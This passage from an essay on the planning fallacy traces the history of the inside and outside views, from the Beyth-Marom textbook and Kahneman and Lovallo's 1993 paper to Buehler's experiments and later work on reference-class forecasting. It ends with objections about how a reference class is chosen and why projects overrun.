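The 1977 passage on planning doesn't mention the curriculum meeting, even though the dates Kahneman later gave place the meeting around 1976 or earlier. Kahneman may well have first noticed the distinction there, as he wrote in 2011, but he and Tversky did not attribute it to the meeting at the time.

### What became of the textbook

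The project in the story is almost certainly the one that produced a Hebrew textbook by Ruth Beyth-Marom and Shlomit Dekel, written at the Hebrew University's School of Education in cooperation with the ministry's Curriculum Center. In the preface, they traced the book to a lecture that Kahneman gave in a seminar organized by Fox, and credited both men with encouraging the curriculum. Beyth-Marom and Lichtenstein (1982) adapted the textbook into English for American students as *An Elementary Approach to Thinking Under Uncertainty*, which the US Army Research Institute published in October of that year.

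The dates are hard to reconcile. Eight years after 1976 is 1984, but the Hebrew book existed by October 1982, less than seven years after the start of 1976. On those dates the team finished faster than every successful team Fox mentions in the later versions, although its time could still fall within the five to nine years of the 1981 version. The meeting may have taken place before 1976. Kahneman placed it in the early 1970s in his 2007 talk, and eight years from 1974 would be 1982. He may also have had a later edition in mind, or some other part of the project, since Beyth-Marom and Dekel called their book "one product" of the curriculum. The Hebrew edition's publication date would help settle this, but the English adaptation doesn't give it, so for now the figure of eight years rests on Kahneman's recollection.

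The claim that the textbook was "never used" also needs qualifying, because some students evidently learned from the material while the team was developing it. The preface thanks five junior high school teachers who taught thinking under uncertainty "long before the textbook was ready", and two other contributors who tried the text in their own classes. *A curriculum to improve thinking under uncertainty* (Beyth-Marom and Dekel, 1983) describes a small-scale evaluation and discusses how to train teachers. Kahneman may have meant that schools never adopted the finished book, which would fit his 2007 remark that the few printed copies went unused.

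In the same talk he called the book completely worthless. Beyth-Marom, Dekel and colleagues (1985) published a commercial edition of the book, *An Elementary Approach To Thinking Under Uncertainty*, and a reviewer in *Science Books & Films* wanted every high school student and adult in America to read it.

### From group percentages to individual chances

The last four chapters of the textbook teach the outside view as a classroom skill. Chapter 8 opens with an invented radio interview. A space scientist puts the chance of contact with intelligent aliens by the year 2000 at 1%, but can't explain why he chose 1% over 5%, and thinks a colleague with the same information would say 10%. A lottery manager puts the chance that a ticket will win at 1 in 800,000, because she sold 800,000 tickets and one will win. Students learn to calculate chances as the manager does. For example, if a class has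 30 men and 10 women, all equally likely to arrive first, the chance that a man arrives first is 75%.

Chapter 9 deals with choosing the group. A Pentagon official asks a security officer whether a Soviet consulate employee is likely to be a spy. She estimates 60%, the proportion of spies among the consulate's staff. When she learns that he works in the economic delegation, she lowers her estimate to 25%. A diagram in the chapter gives 33% for members of the delegation who also fly home every month. The man is also bald, but adding baldness would shrink the group to perhaps two people without making it more informative. Beyth-Marom and Lichtenstein advise students to narrow the group only with details that should change the percentage. Their advice is a rule of thumb for the trade-off between broad and narrow reference classes, which Kahneman and Tversky had left to judgment in 1977.

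Sometimes so many details are relevant that no similar cases remain. Chapter 10 calls these "exceptional problems", and most planners would count their own project as one. The chapter advises students to set most of the details aside, start from a group whose percentage they know reasonably well, and then adjust for each remaining detail that is new, reliable and predictive. This is close to the baseline prediction that Kahneman recommended in 2011. The chapter gives no formula for the size of the adjustment, although there had been one in 1977, so students check their answer by starting again from a different group and seeing whether they reach a similar figure.

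Chapter 11 applies this to two students, aged 19 and 20, who are about to marry. Statistics from the early 1960s showed that 93% of American marriages lasted at least five years. Divorce had since become more common, so Beyth-Marom and Lichtenstein start from 75%, which is itself partly a guess. They then take account of the couple's youth and secure finances, but ignore a rumor of pregnancy that they consider unreliable.

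In the chapter's other example, a survey form belongs to a man over 6 feet 5 inches tall who is either a bank president or a professional basketball player. Most people would say he is almost certainly the player. Beyth-Marom and Lichtenstein point out that there were about 15,000 bank presidents and only 276 players, so before considering his height, the chance that he is a player is about 2%. They guess that 60% of the players and 2% of the presidents are that tall, which gives 166 players and 300 presidents. The chance that he is a player is then 36%, far below the intuitive estimate of 95%.

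But 2% is much too high. American men average about 5 feet 9 inches, with a standard deviation of about 3 inches, so a man of 6 feet 6 inches is three standard deviations above average. In a normal distribution, about 0.13% of men are at least that tall, or about 20 of the 15,000 presidents. The chance that the man is a player is then 166 out of 186, or 89%. Beyth-Marom and Lichtenstein had considered a figure as low as 12 tall presidents and rejected it as too extreme. They were right to start from the number of people in each job, but they greatly underestimated how much his height should change the answer. The intuitive 95% was closer to 89% than their 36% was.

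## Kahneman and Lovallo's 1993 paper and the tests that followed

Kahneman wrote his 1993 paper, *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, with Dan Lovallo, who was then at the business school of the University of California, Berkeley. They argued that decision makers are too ready to treat each problem as unique, which leads to two mistakes they called isolation errors. People choose too cautiously because they judge each risk apart from the other risks they will take in future. They also forecast too optimistically because they judge each plan apart from the results of past plans.

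### Timid choices

A coin toss that pays $200 on heads and costs $100 on tails gains $50 on average, but most people dislike losing money more than they like winning the same amount. If a person weighs losses 2.5 times as heavily as gains, one toss feels like 0.5 × 200 − 0.5 × 2.5 × 100 = −$25, so they refuse it.

If the same person is offered two tosses as a package, she has a 25% chance of winning $400, a 50% chance of winning $100 and a 25% chance of losing $200. The package feels like 100 + 50 − 125 = +$25 to her, so she accepts, although she dislikes losses as much as before. The average gain is $500 over ten tosses and $5,000 over a hundred, while the chance of losing money overall falls from about 17% to about 1 in 2,300. In 1963 the economist Paul Samuelson described a colleague who refused a single toss of this bet but was willing to take a hundred.

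People seldom face a hundred risks as a package. They usually face them one at a time, and each looks different, but if they refuse each for the same reason, they have in effect refused the package. The argument holds only when the risks are largely independent and no loss would ruin anyone. A large company often meets both conditions, but its managers may not. Ten division heads might each turn down a project like the coin toss because a failure would look bad on their records, even though the company would accept all ten.

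One isolation error discourages risk taking and the other encourages it, so they can offset each other. Suppose a project gains $150,000 if it succeeds and loses $100,000 if it fails. It makes money on average if its chance of success is above 40%. An executive who weighs losses twice as heavily as gains will approve it only if she thinks the chance is above 57%. If her forecasts are always 17 percentage points too high, she will approve the right projects. If they are 40 points too high, she will approve projects with a true chance of 20%, which lose $50,000 on average.

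If the executive adopts the outside view and corrects her forecasts but still judges each project alone, she will start rejecting projects with a chance of success between 40% and 57%, which her old optimism let through. She also needs to stop judging projects in isolation.

### Bold forecasts in business

In McKinsey's podcast *How to take the 'outside view'*, Lovallo recalled that he and Kahneman came up with the terms "inside view" and "outside view" in about 1993, though both terms were already in the 1981 report. The 1993 paper applied them to business decisions, connected them with risk taking, and considered how organizations affect both overly cautious choices and overly optimistic forecasts.

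Kahneman and Lovallo kept the earlier definitions of the two views, but stressed that someone taking the outside view doesn't try to predict how the project will unfold. They thought the inside view came naturally because people approach a problem using what they know about it, which is mostly its particular features. They also noticed that some professionals reject the outside view on principle. Doctors and lawyers often object to applying statistics to an individual case, and regard close attention to its details as more serious.

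Kahneman and Lovallo's field evidence included a 1988 survey of nearly 3,000 new business owners by Arnold Cooper, Carolyn Woo and William Dunkelberg. More than 80% of the owners put their chance of success at 70% or better, and a third were certain they would succeed. They were less confident about other businesses like their own, as one would expect if they took the inside view of their own firm. But people who overrate themselves are more likely to start a business, so the survey can't show that planning made the owners optimistic.

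Kahneman and Lovallo also drew on studies of new kinds of process plant, where early cost estimates had been far too low. McKinsey's *Better forecasting for large capital projects* describes the same pattern more generally. The typical first estimate for the largest and most complex investments is less than half the final cost, and managers keep underestimating the remaining cost at every later stage. They set aside contingency funds in proportion to the project's size, but much less than past overruns would justify.

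Head offices could restrain this optimism, since they see many projects at once. Tim Koller, a McKinsey partner who appeared on the podcast with Lovallo, said that corporate planning teams often barely have time to add up the figures business units send them. Incentives can also discourage correction. Lovallo offered to forecast a film studio's next releases and to be paid only if he helped. The studio head declined. He said he picked twelve films a year, expected to hold the job for only a few years, and didn't want evidence that he should have chosen differently.

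### Do people neglect the past?

Buehler and colleagues ran the first thorough experimental tests of the planning fallacy a year later. They asked 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo, all close to finishing an honors thesis, when they would submit it. The students predicted 33.9 days on average and took 55.5. These averages leave out four students who still hadn't finished two semesters later, so the real gap was larger. Only about 30% met their best estimate. When the students assumed that everything would go as badly as possible, they predicted 48.6 days, and just under half finished by then.

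Students who predicted a later date did tend to finish later (the correlation was .77), so their estimates were useful. But the 1977 formula corrects them poorly. With an average of 55.5 days and a ρ of .77, it would move the students' average estimate only from 33.9 to 38.9 days. The formula is designed for estimates that are too extreme in both directions, and it leaves in place most of the optimism that all the forecasters share. Kahneman and Tversky's other suggestion, to look at percentage overruns, suits this case better. If earlier students had also taken 64% longer than they predicted, adding 64% to each estimate would have removed the average error.

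Buehler and colleagues also tested whether students named early dates to impress the researchers. They asked another group about tasks they meant to finish within a week, and told some of them that the study would compare their predictions with the results. The warning made no difference. Among warned and unwarned students together, school projects took 10.7 days against a predicted 5.8, and other tasks, such as fixing a bicycle, took 9.2 against 5.0. The students had felt about 70% to 75% sure of meeting their predictions, but met about 40% of them.

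In a third study, students spoke their thoughts aloud while predicting when they would finish a school project. On average, 71% of their thoughts were about plans for the project and only 3% about what might go wrong. Another 7% were about past projects, mostly successful ones. When later asked to explain why they had once finished late, students gave causes that were more temporary and more specific to that project than those they gave for a friend's lateness. A student who blames a late essay on a broken printer, for example, has little reason to expect the next essay to be late.

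This is good evidence that people rarely think about past results when they predict, but people don't say everything they think. The same students seldom mentioned their deadlines, yet their predictions correlated closely with them (.87), so they could also have used past experience without mentioning it. Students who met their predictions were not significantly more likely to have mentioned the past, but so few students mentioned it that the comparison could hardly have detected a difference.

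### Does using the past help?

To test whether recalling past experience improves predictions, Buehler and colleagues gave 123 students a computer exercise that took about an hour and was due in either one or two weeks. A control group only predicted when they would finish. A second group first recalled how close to the deadline they had finished similar assignments, and was told to keep this in mind. A third group recalled the same thing, then worked out the date they would finish if they followed their usual pattern, and wrote a plausible story of how that could happen.

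| | Control | Recall only | Recall and connect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted days | 5.5 | 5.3 | 7.0 |
| Actual days | 6.8 | 6.3 | 7.0 |
| Average size of error, in days | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Finished by predicted time | 29% | 38% | 60% |

Remembering the past didn't help students unless they also connected it to the present task. The second group had just described their past results and still predicted as if those results didn't apply, which supports Kahneman and Lovallo's view that people treat their own case as unique.

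The third group's predictions were no longer too optimistic on average, but they were just as inaccurate. Some students had become too pessimistic, which balanced those who were still too optimistic. That can be an improvement for someone who mainly wants to avoid missing deadlines, but it doesn't help anyone tell which tasks will run late. Buehler and colleagues also acknowledged that writing a gloomier story might have produced the effect without any reference to the past.

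Predictions based directly on the students' memories of past assignments would have been less accurate. The students remembered usually finishing about 1.3 days before a deadline. With deadlines of 7 and 14 days, that implies an average completion time of about 9 days, but they actually took between 6 and 7. They may have misremembered, or the one-hour exercise may have been too different from the assignments they remembered.

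Other people's predictions had the opposite bias. In the last of the five studies, new students predicted when members of the control group would finish. They predicted 8.5 days on average, while the control group had predicted 5.5 and taken 6.8. Almost half of these observers mentioned the other person's past, compared with 2% of the people doing the exercise. But observers who saw only the person's plans still predicted 8.0 days, so most of their extra caution came from something else. Observers were also much more likely than the people doing the exercise to think of things that might go wrong.

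Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012), in *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, tested the remedy on business forecasts. Their first study dealt with private-equity investors, who buy companies to sell them later at a profit. They found that a reference class performed better than a few comparisons the investor already knew well. McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters* describes what appears to be the same exercise. A team first forecast the return on a current investment by setting out the steps involved, and its median forecast was about 50%. The team then compared the deal with categories of similar investments and saw that its forecast was more than double the return on the most similar ones.

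Simple Model's *Challenges Forecasting Private Equity Returns*, a trade blog post that relies on David Epstein's book *Range*, gives different figures. It reports that investors forecast returns 50% higher on their own deals than on comparable ones, and lowered those forecasts sharply once they noticed the gap. In both versions, the investors' forecasts were hard to reconcile with their views of similar deals. But a lower forecast can still be wrong, so the revision alone is weak evidence of better accuracy.

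The second study is more informative because box-office revenues are known. People read a short description of a film, looked at its poster, and rated its similarity to other films that the researchers had chosen by genre, actors and story line. The method weights past cases by their similarity to the new one. If one film earned $60 million and has a similarity of 0.9, and another earned $20 million and has a similarity of 0.3, the weighted average is $50 million and the simple average is $40 million. Lovallo and colleagues found that their version of this method forecast revenue better than regression models, which predict from features such as the budget.

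On the podcast, Lovallo said that each film had a reference class of 40 others and that adding the similarity ratings to the usual variables reduced the average error to 25%. He contrasted this with the studio head's claim that his own errors averaged 100%. The comparison is loose, because the studio head's examples were films he expected to earn $100 million that instead earned $50 million or $150 million, which are both errors of 50% relative to the forecast. The comparison with regression models is better evidence, but it supports a mixture of the inside and outside views, because the reference class supplies the revenues and people's impressions of the particular film determine how much weight each revenue gets.

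### Choosing a class to suit the answer

Forecasters can often determine the forecast by their choice of reference class. *inside outside view*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of two people forecasting the effects of the Internet. One compares it with agriculture and the other with television, and both can claim to be taking the outside view. They can't settle the dispute without discussing what the Internet is like, which requires the inside view.

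Lovallo's answer is that everyone involved, including the most senior decision maker, should agree on the cases before seeing their results. This prevents people from replacing a class because they dislike its results, but the original choice may still be a poor one. In *Reference Class Selection in Similarity-Based Forecasting of Sales Growth* (2021), Theising, Wied and Ziggel used data to choose comparable companies and found that past operating margins were particularly useful for predicting the range of future sales growth. Their approach needs a large set of past cases, so it suits company sales better than a project with few precedents.

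Lovallo also argued that even a new invention has a reference class. His example was the music company EMI, which entered the medical market in the 1970s with the first CT scanner and left after heavy losses to established competitors. He suggested comparing EMI with other newcomers to medical devices, whose chances were low. That class is sensible, but he chose it knowing that EMI had failed in the market. In 1972, someone could reasonably have compared EMI with companies that had invented a valuable product before anyone else.

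### Other reasons why projects overrun

Promoters may understate costs on purpose. The builders of the Channel Tunnel forecast a cost of £4.9 billion, and by 1994 the expected cost was at least £10 billion. The overrun looks the same whether it came from honest optimism or from the deliberate understatement that Flyvbjerg emphasized. The Waterloo studies show that people underestimate even when they have little reason to deceive anyone, but the studies can't show how much of a billion-pound overrun comes from honest optimism.

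A reference class of past overruns can correct for both deception and honest optimism, since the overruns reflect both. Transportation was the first field to use the method, according to *From Nobel Prize to project management*, and Lovallo said that Britain now requires it for transportation projects. The method works less well once promoters expect the correction. If officials always add 40% to estimates, a promoter who wants a project to appear to cost £10 million can submit an estimate of £7.1 million.

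Overruns can also occur when nobody is biased. Suppose five contractors make honest estimates for a job that will cost $10 million, with errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of $1 million. The lowest of the five will average about $8.8 million, so a client who always picks the lowest bid will see overruns of about 13%. This selection effect can't explain the thesis or computer-exercise results, because nobody selected those students for their optimism, but it could account for part of the overruns in industry.

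Selection affects the outside view too. Records usually cover projects that somebody approved, and these tend to be better than the average proposal. A firm that uses their results to judge every new proposal will be too optimistic about the weaker ones.

*An Economic Model of the Planning Fallacy* offers a different psychological explanation, that people enjoy expecting a task to be easy and this pleasure can outweigh the harm of planning badly. The model predicts that paying people for accurate forecasts will reduce the planning fallacy, while paying them to finish quickly will make it worse. Existing experiments generally fit both predictions. This evidence counts against a purely cognitive account in which people fail to think of the past. It is easier to reconcile with Kahneman and Tversky's more modest position in 1977, that wishful thinking is only part of the explanation.

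### When the details should count

The remaining objection is that some cases do differ from their class. *The Outside View's Domain*, an essay on LessWrong, illustrates this with a parody in which Plato reasons that waking comes from sleeping, so life must come from death. When his companion replies that these are different things, Plato accuses him of rejecting the outside view. The essay argues that statistics of past cases work well when much the same process produces the new case, as with student essays, and poorly when the causes are different.

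Kahneman's claim for the outside view was compatible with this. In a McKinsey Quarterly excerpt from his 2011 book, he wrote that a properly chosen reference class indicates "where the ballpark is". The thesis study suggests that the details of a case can also deserve considerable weight, since students' own estimates predicted well who would finish before whom.
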